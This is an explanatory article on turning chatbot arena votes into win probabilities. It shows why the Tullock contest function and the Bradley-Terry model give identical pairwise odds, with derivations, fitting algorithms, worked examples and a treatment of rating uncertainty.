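# Win probabilities from chatbot arena votes by the Tullock contest function and Bradley-Terry ratings

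## Arena votes, ratings and contest functions

A chatbot arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The operator turns the votes into a rating for each model, and any two ratings imply a win probability, the chance that a person will prefer one model's answer to the other's. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. Economists calculate chances of winning with the Tullock contest success function, which they apply to lawsuits, lobbying and advertising campaigns. For two competitors, the formulas are the same apart from notation. But they were developed to answer different questions, and the economists' version includes effort, which has no obvious counterpart in a vote between two chatbots.

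### One battle

Researchers at LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena, the first large site of this kind, in April 2023, and a company now runs it under the name Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and the platform selects two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor may continue the conversation with both models before voting for one of them, for a tie, or to reject both answers as bad. The platform reveals the models' names after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes this procedure for the votes it analyses from 2023 and 2024, and Arena's *How It Works* gives the same sequence of prompt, comparison, vote and reveal.

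Visitors can also pick two models and vote with the names visible, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes don't affect the leaderboard. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the site's methods, explains that voters compare answers instead of scoring them because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard. Later evidence supports this choice. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models and found that voters became steadily more likely to call both answers bad, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

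*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, reported about 4,700 votes on nine models. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. That is an average of about a hundred votes for each of the 90,951 possible pairs, but the votes are spread very unevenly. Under the rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (Arena, 2026), Arena retires old models from battle and often gives new and leading ones extra battles. A small chatbot from early 2023 and a leading model from late 2026 may never have been paired.

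When two models have never faced each other, there are no past wins to count, but a formula that assigns each model a single number can still give a win probability, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

### Odds, strengths and ratings

Suppose that, with ties dropped, 100 people choose between answers from models A and B, and 75 prefer A. A's win probability is 75/100, or 0.75. Its odds are its wins divided by its losses, 75/25 = 3, or "3 to 1". Its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.10. B's win probability is 0.25, its odds are 1/3 and its log-odds are about −1.10. An even match has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, which for A is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75.

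The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a positive number, its strength s. The probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time. Strengths of 300 and 100 give the same answer, because only the ratio matters. The odds of i over j are s_i/s_j, and the log-odds are the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model replaces n(n − 1)/2 separate pairwise probabilities with n − 1 free numbers. For Arena's text leaderboard, that means 426 numbers instead of 90,951. However, the model cannot represent some patterns, such as a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

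Leaderboards rarely print strengths. They print ratings on the scale familiar from chess, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. A model's rating R is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant that is the same for every model. To rewrite the Bradley-Terry formula in ratings, divide its top and bottom by s_i. This leaves 1/(1 + s_j/s_i), and on the Elo scale s_j/s_i equals 10^(-(R_i - R_j)/400). So

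P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-(R_i - R_j)/400))

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a win probability of 10/11 (about 91%). Model A in the example above has odds of 3 to 1, so its rating would be about 191 points higher than B's.

Gaps at the top of a real leaderboard are far smaller. In Arena's November list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Neon was third with 1,512. On the Elo scale, that 15-point gap gives Carbon a 52.2% chance of beating Neon. The formula allows only wins and losses, so the meaning of that figure depends on how ties are counted. If a tie counts as half a win, 52.2% is the share of wins plus half the share of ties.

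Arena has said that it usually multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". This produces the Elo scale only if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms. If they were natural logarithms, a 400-point difference would mean odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the formula above would give win probabilities that are too lopsided. The formula in Zheng and colleagues' launch post uses base 10.

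Arena first computed its ratings by the Elo method, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS explained its move to a Bradley-Terry fit in a December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). It had the complete record of battles and could compute all the ratings together. Most of the models were also fixed, whereas a chess player improves or declines, so the order of the games should not matter. The move changed how Arena estimates ratings but not how a rating gap converts to a win probability. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, still uses Bradley-Terry.

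### Contests and the Tullock function

In economics, a contest is one in which rivals commit resources to improve their chances of winning a prize. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, list advertising, patent races, lobbying, litigation, war and sport among the applications. The resources are called effort, written x below. Effort can be hours of work, money, or something money buys, such as advertising messages or military capacity.

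A contest success function turns contestants' efforts into chances of winning. The chances add up to one, and each contestant's chance rises with its own effort and falls as its rivals' efforts rise. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón uses the example of two political parties that buy advertising, where each party's chance of taking office equals its share of total spending.

Economists treat this function as one part of a larger game, in which each contestant values the prize, bears the cost of its effort, and decides how much to spend while its rivals do the same. Suppose two rivals each value a prize at 100, effort costs 1 per unit, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. By Corchón's solution for identical contestants, each spends 25 in equilibrium. Each wins half the time, and together they spend half the value of the prize.

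The most common contest success function is the one that Gordon Tullock used:

P(i wins) = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + ... + x_n^r)

Here n is the number of contestants and r is the contest exponent, the power to which each effort is raised. (Jia and colleagues write it as μ and Corchón as ε.) If nobody makes any effort, each contestant has a chance of 1/n. With r = 1 the function is simply the share of total effort, so a contestant that spends 60 against a rival's 40 wins 60% of the time. Other exponents turn the same spending into quite different chances:

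| Contest exponent r | Chance of winning with 60 against 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 51.0% |
| 0.5 | 55.1% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69.2% |
| 10 | 98.3% |
| Limit as r grows without bound | 100% |

As r approaches zero, effort stops mattering and the contest becomes a fair lottery. As r grows very large, the higher effort always wins, even if its lead is small. Economists call that limit an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays and only the highest gets the prize. Between these limits, a higher r leaves less to luck. Jia and colleagues describe contests with a low r as "noisy" and those with a high r as highly discriminating.

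The Tullock function depends only on the ratio of efforts. Spending 60 against 40 gives the same chances as spending 6 against 4, whether the unit is dollars or cents. Some other contest functions lack this property, including the logit form, which replaces x^r with an exponential of x. Its chances depend on the difference between the efforts, so changing the unit changes the odds. Corchón cites a 1996 proof by Stergios Skaperdas that the power form is the only one to combine independence of units with five other conditions. Corchón finds four of the five reasonable but calls the fifth, a consistency condition on what happens when some contestants drop out, debatable. This condition has no effect with only two contestants but matters a good deal with three or more. In that case, an alternative is Alcalde and Dahm's serial contest function, which builds the probabilities from the steps between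 ranked contestants.

### Origins

The Bradley-Terry formula is half a century older than the Tullock contest function. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess and called the strengths *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Fang and colleagues date his paper to 1929, while Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, date it to 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, for whom the model is named, rediscovered it independently in 1952.

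In 1959 R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula from an assumption about how people choose. His choice axiom holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Hamilton and colleagues show that choice probabilities satisfy the axiom if and only if each option has a fixed strength and is chosen with probability proportional to that strength. Tullock's function followed in 1980, in work on rent-seeking, the economists' term for spending resources to capture a privilege such as a monopoly. Jia and colleagues class contest functions as probabilistic choice functions and say that, to their knowledge, Luce was the first to propose them, though they also mention a 1958 advertising game that used the ratio form.

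### What effort could mean for a chatbot

In a chatbot arena, the platform picks the pair and each model answers the prompt. Neither model exerts effort in the economist's sense, because it does not weigh the value of a prize against the cost of trying harder and has no rival's spending to respond to. The companies behind the models do spend a great deal of money, but much of it goes on training long before the battle begins.

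It is not obvious what x should stand for. If x^r is just another name for strength, the Tullock function fits arena votes exactly as well as Bradley-Terry and adds nothing for a pair of answers. The more ambitious option is to measure some input, such as money, computing power or the number of attempts at an answer, and test whether it predicts the winner.

A rough calculation with Arena's own figures shows that the measure of effort needs some care. The November leaderboard gives a median cost per task of $0.46 for Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting and $0.05 for Gemini 4 Carbon. With cost as effort and r = 1, Claude should win 90% of the time. Its rating of 1,502 is 25 points below Gemini's, which on the Elo scale implies about 46%, with a tie again counted as half a win. No positive r can produce that figure, because the function then always favours the more expensive model. Jia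 and colleagues describe a version of the function that multiplies each contestant's term by its own factor, so that rivals can get different results from the same spending. But giving every model its own factor is very nearly the same as giving it its own Bradley-Terry strength, so measured effort is then useful only if it explains something that the ratings alone do not.

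## Why the two formulas give the same odds for a pair

If nobody has measured the efforts in the Tullock function, an analyst has to estimate them from the arena votes, just as with Bradley-Terry strengths. It then makes no difference which formula the analyst fits. With ties dropped, both give the same odds for any pair of answers, so no number of votes can show that one fits better.

### One substitution

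For two models i and j, the Tullock function is

P(i beats j) = x_i^r / (x_i^r + x_j^r)

where r and both efforts are positive. Now write s_i for x_i^r and s_j for x_j^r. The formula becomes

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

which is Bradley-Terry. The substitution also works in reverse. Given any strengths and any positive r, set each effort to x_i = s_i^(1/r). Raising that effort to the power r gives s_i again, so the Tullock function returns the Bradley-Terry probability. Each formula can therefore produce every set of win probabilities that the other can.

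In logarithms, the substitution is log s_i = r log x_i. The log-odds of i over j are r times the difference in log effort, and on the Elo scale

R_i − R_j = 400 r log10(x_i / x_j)

Ten times the effort is worth 400r rating points, and twice the effort is worth about 120r.

### Why votes cannot determine r

In the earlier example of 100 battles, A had a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1. Many combinations of effort and exponent describe this result equally well:

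| Contest exponent r | A's effort | B's effort | A's win probability | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 75% | 191 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 191 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1 | 75% | 191 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 1 | 75% | 191 |

If we double the exponent r and replace every model's effort x with √x, the win probabilities stay the same, because (√x)^(2r) = x^r. More generally, we can multiply r by any positive number c and replace each x with x^(1/c) without changing any probability.

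Both formulas are usually fitted by maximizing the likelihood, which is the probability that a fit gives to the votes people cast. For the 100 battles above, the natural logarithm of the likelihood is 75 ln 0.75 + 25 ln 0.25, or about −56.2, in every row of the table. The likelihood for a whole arena is the product of the likelihoods for each pair of models, so it is the same under both formulas because each pair's likelihood is.

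A Tullock fit to the 427 models on Arena's November text leaderboard would have 428 unknowns, one effort per model plus r, but the votes can determine only 426 of them because the unit of effort and the value of r are both arbitrary. Setting r and one model's effort to 1 removes the two extra unknowns. Software that counts r as a free parameter might rank the Tullock fit slightly lower on a criterion that penalises complexity, even though r is redundant. An analyst who starts from prior beliefs about efforts could also get slightly different estimates from one who starts from prior beliefs about ratings. That difference would come from the priors, since the votes enter both calculations in the same way.

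Votes can provide information about the ratio of two exponents. If each model has the same effort on coding prompts as on poetry prompts, and all the log-odds are twice as large for coding, then r for coding is twice r for poetry, though the level of either exponent remains arbitrary.

### Ratio and difference forms

Economists do recognise a choice of formula that looks similar to this one. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued that Tullock's function, the ratio form, represents only one of two main families. The other is the difference form, also known as the logit form:

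P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x_i − x_j)))

Here b is a positive number that determines how much each extra unit of effort counts.

Taking logarithms turns the ratio form into the difference form. If y = ln x, then x^r = exp(ry), so a ratio form in x is a difference form in y with b = r. Jia and colleagues call the two forms "isomorphic" up to this transformation. Bradley-Terry is written both ways, as a ratio of strengths and as a difference of ratings. Leaderboard research often uses the difference form. For example, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) gives each model a latent skill coefficient, which can be any real number and corresponds to the logarithm of a strength.

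The choice becomes a real one when x is something measured, such as dollars, because an analyst can no longer replace x by its logarithm and call the result effort. Suppose both forms give a 60% chance of winning to a contestant that spends 60 against 40. This requires r = 1 in the ratio form and b of about 0.020 in the difference form. Their predictions for other budgets are quite different:

| Spending | Ratio form | Difference form |
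|---|---|---|
| 6 against 4 | 60% | 51.0% |
| 60 against 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 600 against 400 | 60% | 98.3% |

Hirshleifer's argument for the difference form started from the case where one side makes no effort. In the ratio form, that side is certain to lose to any opponent that makes even a little effort. The difference form still gives it some chance, which he thought more realistic for a country that surrenders but does not lose everything. The logarithmic translation between the two forms also fails in this case, because zero has no logarithm.

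The forms also lead contestants to behave differently. Under the ratio form, two rivals never both make zero effort in equilibrium, because either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100% with the slightest effort. Hirshleifer showed that under the difference form, with b = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, zero effort by both is an equilibrium. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first makes an effort of about 66 and the second makes none, but the second still has a 6.7% chance of winning.

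His other argument was that an army should gain most from extra troops when the two sides are about equal, which is where the difference form is steepest. With r = 3 and an opponent's effort of 100, the ratio form is steepest at an effort of about 79, where the chance of winning is only one third. All of these arguments concern real inputs with a real zero, so they are no reason to prefer one form for estimated strengths, which are always positive and have no natural unit.

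### The derivation from axioms

One way to justify a formula for win probabilities is to list properties they should have and show that only this formula satisfies them. Luce's choice axiom is one such property, and it concerns a menu, the set of answers a judge sees at one time. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) states the axiom for contests as the requirement that a contestant's chance of winning the whole contest equals the chance that someone in its group wins, multiplied by its chance of winning a contest restricted to that group.

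Suppose people prefer A to C with odds of 3 to 1, and B to C with odds of 2 to 1. Under the axiom, these odds stay the same when people choose among all three answers, so the probabilities of choosing A, B and C must be in the proportion 3 : 2 : 1. A wins 50% of the time, B 33.3% and C 16.7%. The axiom also implies that A has odds of 3 to 2 over B. The same procedure works for any number of answers. One answer serves as the reference, with a strength of 1, and the strength of each other answer equals its odds against the reference.

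This argument does not involve effort. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, included effort and also used a form of independence from irrelevant alternatives, the principle that third parties should not affect the contest between two others. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, note that later economists interpreted his condition as an analogue of Luce's axiom. Skaperdas also assumed that more effort raises a contestant's chance and that contestants who swap efforts also swap chances. Under these assumptions, every contestant's strength is the same increasing function of its effort, f(x), which could be x, x², 1 + x or an exponential.

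The power function follows from one more assumption, independence of units, which economists call homogeneity of degree zero. Yu proves this by supposing that everyone doubles their effort. The odds stay the same only if every contestant's f grows by the same factor. This must hold whatever the starting efforts, so the factor must be the same at every level of effort. The same argument applies to tripling or any other multiple. The only continuous increasing functions that behave this way are powers of x times a constant, and the power must be the same for everyone, or doubling would change the odds.

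If adding the same amount to every effort leaves the probabilities unchanged, f is an exponential instead, which gives the difference form. Skaperdas derived both forms. Choosing between Hirshleifer's two families therefore means choosing whether the probabilities should stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number or when the same amount is added to everyone's effort.

Economists have since relaxed some of these assumptions. Riis and Clark (1997), in a note also titled *Contest success functions*, derived a version in which each contestant has its own factor a_i, so that its strength is a_i x_i^r. Yu weakens homogeneity and obtains b_i + a_i x_i^r, where b_i is a contestant's headstart before any effort. In one of Yu's examples, strength is 1 + x and three contestants have efforts of 2, 1 and 0. The first has a 3/6 chance of winning and the third has a 1/6 chance.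 If all the efforts double, the first contestant's chance rises to 5/9, so the function is not homogeneous. It still satisfies Luce's axiom, and it avoids Hirshleifer's objection about zero effort.

When strengths are estimated from votes, Luce's axiom is enough to give the Bradley-Terry formula. Homogeneity adds nothing because these strengths have no unit to change. It matters when x is measured, and it can then be false.

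These proofs are also difficult to apply to arenas because, as Yu points out, they need at least three contestants, and counterexamples exist for two. We can construct one by letting i's chance of beating j be the area under the standard normal curve to the left of log(x_i/x_j). This chance rises with i's effort, treats both contestants alike and doesn't depend on the unit of effort, but it is not the Tullock function. Luce's axiom cannot exclude it, because with only two contestants there is no third option whose presence could matter. Arena voters always see two answers, so they never face the larger menus that the axiom describes.

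Another derivation uses only pairwise odds and assumes the product rule, under which the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Hamilton and colleagues trace this approach to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good. As before, each model's strength s is its odds against a reference model. By the product rule, the odds of i over j are the odds of i over the reference times the odds of the reference over j, or s_i/s_j. We can test the rule against real arena votes.

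### The derivation from noise

Another approach starts from how a single vote might come about. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a thing makes a slightly different impression each time a person judges it, and that the person prefers whichever thing makes the stronger impression at the time. In the arena, each answer's impression would be its model's rating plus random noise. If the noise follows the extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, the win probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry.

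Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, gave a version for contests. A contestant's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the highest performance wins. The shocks are independent and follow the inverse exponential distribution. Leaving out a scale constant that cancels later, the chance that a shock is no larger than z is

exp(−z^(−r))

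Contestant i's performance is at most y when its shock is at most y/x_i. The chance of this is exp(−x_i^r y^(−r)), or exp(−s_i y^(−r)) with s_i = x_i^r as before. Differentiating gives the probability density of i's performance:

r s_i y^(−r−1) exp(−s_i y^(−r))

For i to win with a performance of y, j's performance must be below y, which has probability exp(−s_j y^(−r)). Multiplying these two expressions and adding up over all possible values of y gives

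P(i beats j) = ∫ r s_i y^(−r−1) exp(−(s_i + s_j) y^(−r)) dy, from 0 to infinity

The integrand is s_i/(s_i + s_j) times the derivative of exp(−(s_i + s_j) y^(−r)). That exponential rises from 0 to 1 as y goes from 0 to infinity, so the integral is s_i/(s_i + s_j).

Taking logarithms shows that Jia's version and the Gumbel version are the same. Log performance is log effort plus the log of the shock, and the log of an inverse exponential shock has a Gumbel distribution. Its standard deviation is about 1.28/r, so a higher r means less noise. Votes cannot determine r because they depend only on the size of the gaps in log effort relative to the noise. Taking the square root of every effort halves the gaps, and doubling r halves the noise, so doing both leaves the odds unchanged. On the Elo scale, the noise in each answer always has a standard deviation of about 223 points. The 15-point gap between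 Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon is small by comparison, so Carbon's chance of winning is close to even.

Statisticians knew this result long before economists did. Hamilton and colleagues credit a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh with deriving Bradley-Terry from the inverse exponential, also called the Fréchet distribution. In economics, Fu, Lu and Wang say in *"Reverse" nested lottery contests* (2014) that Jia rediscovered an equivalence that Clark and Riis had pointed out in 1996.

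Jia showed that, with more than two contestants, no other distribution of independent shocks produces the Tullock function in this set-up. With two contestants, other distributions also produce it, such as the ordinary exponential when r = 1. Another example comes from Fu and colleagues, who study a "worst-shot" contest, in which each contestant's most severe mistake counts and the noise follows the extreme-value distribution for minimums. The usual Tullock function fits a contest in which each contestant's most favourable shock counts.

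For a pair, the worst-shot formula also reduces to s_i/(s_i + s_j), but with three contestants the two formulas give different odds. If the strengths are 3, 2 and 1, the usual function gives chances of 50%, 33.3% and 16.7%, while the worst-shot formula gives 53.2%, 33.9% and 12.9%. Battles between two answers therefore cannot show whether voters reward the best thing in an answer or punish the worst.

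### A different curve

Normally distributed noise gives a different model, called probit or Thurstone-Mosteller. Thompson and Singh's paper suggests that if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution will be close to normal, but if it is the largest of them, its distribution will be close to an extreme-value distribution.

The probit model and the logistic model, which is Bradley-Terry under another name, are hard to tell apart. Jia and colleagues describe a 1965 comparison in which probit predicted three data sets considerably better, and a 1966 comparison in which the logistic model was more accurate on all six data sets. According to a later survey, a statistical test between them would need an unrealistic amount of data.

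Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C two thirds of the time. The product rule gives A odds of 3 × 2 = 6 over C, a win probability of 85.7%. Probit instead adds the distances between models on the normal curve, which gives 86.5%. Even if the first two probabilities were known exactly, it would take about 7,000 votes between A and C for the difference between these predictions to reach two standard errors.

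The Bradley-Terry and probit predictions differ more for upsets between opponents of very different strength. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry gives C a 1.2% chance against A, and probit gives it 0.5%. With enough votes on such pairs, an arena could in principle distinguish these two models. It could never distinguish Tullock from Bradley-Terry, because they give the same odds for every pair. The serial contest function also differs from Bradley-Terry, even for two contestants.

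### What the economic version is worth

If votes are the only data, the Tullock function just renames the strength in Bradley-Terry. The economic derivations show which assumptions lead to the formula, but Bradley-Terry already had derivations of its own.

The Tullock function becomes useful when someone measures effort x, because the exponent r then has a concrete meaning. Doubling x multiplies the odds by 2^r. Suppose a model answers each prompt twice, using four times as much computing the second time, and people prefer the second answer two thirds of the time. The odds are 2 to 1, so 4^r = 2 and r = 0.5. Each doubling of computing then adds about 60 rating points. Homogeneity also implies that going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of computing gives the same odds as going from 10,000 to 20,000. If the odds differ, the analyst can try a headstart or the difference form.

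Jia and colleagues warn that effort is generally unobservable and that substitutes for it, such as spending, introduce measurement error. Estimating r also requires data on the same model at more than one level of effort. If each model appears at only one level, separate factors a_i can reproduce the Bradley-Terry strengths for any value of r, so the votes cannot determine r.

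## Fitting strengths to votes and converting ratings into probabilities

Since the Tullock function and Bradley-Terry give the same odds for every pair, one procedure fits both. The analyst counts the wins for each pair, checks that the votes link all the models, and finds the strengths that make the votes most likely. The analyst then fixes an anchor, puts the strengths on the Elo scale, and converts rating gaps into win probabilities. The following example uses three invented models and no ties.

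### Counting the votes

Suppose A, B and C meet in 100 battles per pair:

| Pair | Votes for the first model | Votes for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 75 | 25 |

Let w_ij be the number of times i beats j, n_ij the number of votes between them, and W_i the total wins for i. Here every n_ij is 100, and the totals are W_A = 135, W_B = 100 and W_C = 65. The fit depends only on the W_i and the n_ij, not on the content of the prompts.

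### Checking that the votes link the models

A chain of common opponents is necessary but not sufficient for the votes to determine a finite set of strengths. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Lester Ford that gives the exact condition. No matter how the models are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other.

The condition can fail in two ways. If two groups of models have never been matched against each other, the votes contain no information about the gap between them. If they have been matched but one group won every battle between them, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so the estimated gap is infinite. This happens, for example, when a new model has won all of its first ten battles.

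More votes usually solve the problem, and Arena collects at least 1,000 for a model before listing it. An analyst who can't wait can add a prior, which works like a few imaginary votes. Suppose the new model's ten opponents all have a strength of 1, and the analyst uses a gamma prior with shape 2 and rate 1, which peaks at 1. One of the updates that Fang and colleagues describe then gives the new model a strength of √11, or about 3.3, and a 77% chance of winning its next battle. With so few votes, that figure depends heavily on the prior.

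### Maximising the likelihood

The likelihood of a set of strengths is

L = product over all pairs of [s_i/(s_i + s_j)]^(w_ij) × [s_j/(s_i + s_j)]^(w_ji)

and its logarithm is

ln L = sum over all i and j of w_ij ln[s_i/(s_i + s_j)]

At the maximum, a small change in any one strength leaves ln L unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives

W_i = sum over j of n_ij s_i/(s_i + s_j)

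The right-hand side is the number of wins that the strengths predict for model i. The best fit therefore reproduces every model's total wins exactly, although its predictions for individual pairs can be off. Rearranging gives the update that Zermelo used in his original paper:

s_i = W_i / sum over j of [n_ij/(s_i + s_j)]

The strengths appear on both sides of the equation, so the analyst starts with a guess, calculates the right-hand side, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats until the strengths barely change. If all three models start at 1, the first round gives A a strength of 135/(100/2 + 100/2) = 1.35, while B stays at 1 and C falls to 0.65. After each round, the analyst divides all the strengths by B's to keep B at 1.

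Zermelo's update always reaches the maximum when one exists, but *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that it can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, found a different rearrangement that reaches the same answer, sometimes more than a hundred times faster:

s_i = sum over j of [w_ij s_j/(s_i + s_j)] / sum over j of [w_ji/(s_i + s_j)]

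For the three models, with B's strength set to 1 after each round, the two updates give:

| Round | A (Zermelo) | C (Zermelo) | A (Newman) | C (Newman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.350 | 0.650 | 1.439 | 0.574 |
| 2 | 1.505 | 0.606 | 1.667 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 1.580 | 0.606 | 1.636 | 0.609 |
| Final value | 1.640 | 0.610 | 1.640 | 0.610 |

Zermelo's update needs seven rounds to bring A as close to its final value as Newman's does in three. Newman's figures here come from updating one model at a time and using each new strength immediately. Fang and colleagues report that the speed depends on this. Newman's update may fail to converge if all the models change at once and almost all the battles are between two separate groups.

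Arena's original Elo method takes even less computation, but it does not find the maximum. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a fit to the whole record converges to the true scores, if they exist, but running scores like Elo's do not.

### The result in both notations

The votes in the example are symmetrical, so the step in log-strength from C to B is the same as the step from B to A. Call it d. A should win 135 of its 200 battles, so its chances against B and C must add up to 1.35:

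1/(1 + e^(−d)) + 1/(1 + e^(−2d)) = 1.35

The solution is d ≈ 0.494. It predicts that A beats B 62.1% of the time, B beats C 62.1% of the time, and A beats C 72.9% of the time. With 100 battles per pair, A's predicted wins total 62.1 + 72.9 = 135, as required.

None of the three predictions matches the votes exactly, because the votes do not quite follow the product rule. Multiplying two odds of 60 to 40 gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 over C, or 69.2%, but A won 75% of those battles. The fitted 72.9% falls between these two values. A discrepancy this small could easily be due to chance, since a percentage based on 100 votes has a standard error of more than four points.

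The strengths also need an anchor, because only their ratios matter. The table below fixes B. Multiplying d by 400/ln 10 turns it into rating points, and the step comes to 86. The Tullock version takes the strengths as efforts if r = 1 and their square roots if r = 2:

| Model | Strength, or effort with r = 1 | Effort with r = 2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.640 | 1.280 | 1,086 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
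| C | 0.610 | 0.781 | 914 |

With r = 2, A's chance against C is 1.280²/(1.280² + 0.781²), which is again 72.9%.

The anchor can be any model, or the average of all the ratings. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Chatbot Arena fixed the open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct at 1,114. Because the anchor is arbitrary, only gaps between ratings from the same fit have meaning. A single rating of 1,500 has none, and neither does the difference between a coding rating and a text rating.

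### Converting published ratings

On 22 November 2026, Arena gave Gemini 4 Carbon a rating of 1,527. The Elo formula gives these chances against three other models on the list:

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Gap | Carbon's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

For the middle row, the calculation is 1/(1 + 10^(−91/400)) = 1/(1 + 0.592) = 0.628.

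Near an even match, each rating point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the stronger model's win probability. At a gap of 222 points, each further point adds about 0.10. A win probability of p corresponds to a gap of 400 log10[p/(1 − p)], so 55% corresponds to a gap of about 35 points and 60% to about 70.

These percentages count a tie as half a win, which pulls them towards 50%. In Arena's mid-November table without ties, the gap between Carbon and Granite was 298 points, which gives the higher-rated model an 84.8% chance of winning.

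### From an uncertain gap to an uncertain probability

Arena prints an interval next to each rating. In Arena's mid-November table with ties included, Carbon had 1,526 ± 10 and Argon 1,522 ± 5. A win probability depends on the gap, and the uncertainty of a gap is not simply a matter of putting two such intervals together. The variance of the gap between models i and j is

Var(R_i − R_j) = Var(R_i) + Var(R_j) − 2 Cov(R_i, R_j)

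The last term, the covariance, measures how much the errors in the two ratings move together. Separate intervals for the two ratings do not include it. It can be large because the models share opponents and an anchor and may also have played each other.

In the three-model example, the size of each model's own error depends on the choice of anchor, but the error in the gap between A and C does not. These are the standard errors in rating points:

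| Anchor | A's rating | C's rating | Gap, ignoring covariance | Gap, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's rating | 30 | 30 | 42 | 31 |
| Average of all three | 18 | 18 | 25 | 31 |
| C's rating | 31 | 0 | 31 | 31 |

If B is the anchor, lucky wins for B lower the ratings of both A and C, so the errors in those ratings tend to move together and partly cancel in the difference between them. If the average is the anchor, an error that raises A's rating must lower the others, and ignoring the covariance makes the difference look more certain than it is.

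The correct 95% interval for the gap runs from 111 to 232 points. Converting its two ends gives A a 65.5% to 79.2% chance of beating C. The 100 direct votes alone give a wider range, from 65.6% to 82.5%. The battles with B narrow the range by adding indirect information about A and C, but that information is reliable only if the Bradley-Terry model is right.

An analyst with the votes can get the covariances from the fit, or use the bootstrap: draw a new sample of votes at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, refit all the ratings, record the gap, and do this many times. The middle 95% of the recorded gaps is the interval. Someone who has only the published table can get a rough answer by assuming that the errors are independent, squaring the two margins, adding them and taking the square root. For Carbon in mid-November, this gives:

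| Opponent | Gap | Carbon's win probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 ± 11 | 49.0% to 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90 ± 11 | 61.2% to 64.1% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 222 ± 14 | 76.8% to 79.6% |

The plausible range for Carbon's chance of beating Argon is narrow and includes values on both sides of 50%. The votes are good evidence that the two are closely matched, but they leave it largely unclear which is better.

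Checking whether two intervals overlap is also a poor test of whether one model is ahead. In the same table, Meta's Muse Wonder had 1,511 ± 6, so its interval just touched Argon's at 1,517. But if the errors are independent, the gap between them was 11 ± 8, which excludes zero. Arena uses interval overlap to compute what it calls the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and the same rule in reverse gives its worst possible rank. Muse Wonder's spread ran from 1 to 8. The rule is cautious and can treat two models as tied when their gap is probably real.

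The intervals also suggest that Arena's ratings are on the Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In the version without ties, Carbon had 3,309 votes and an interval of ±13. If most of its battles were fairly even, its log-odds would have a standard error of about 2/√3,309 = 0.035 and a 95% interval of ±0.068. This is ±12 points on the Elo scale, close to the published figure, but ±27 points if a gap of 400 means odds of 2.7 to 1.

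### What Arena adds to the fit

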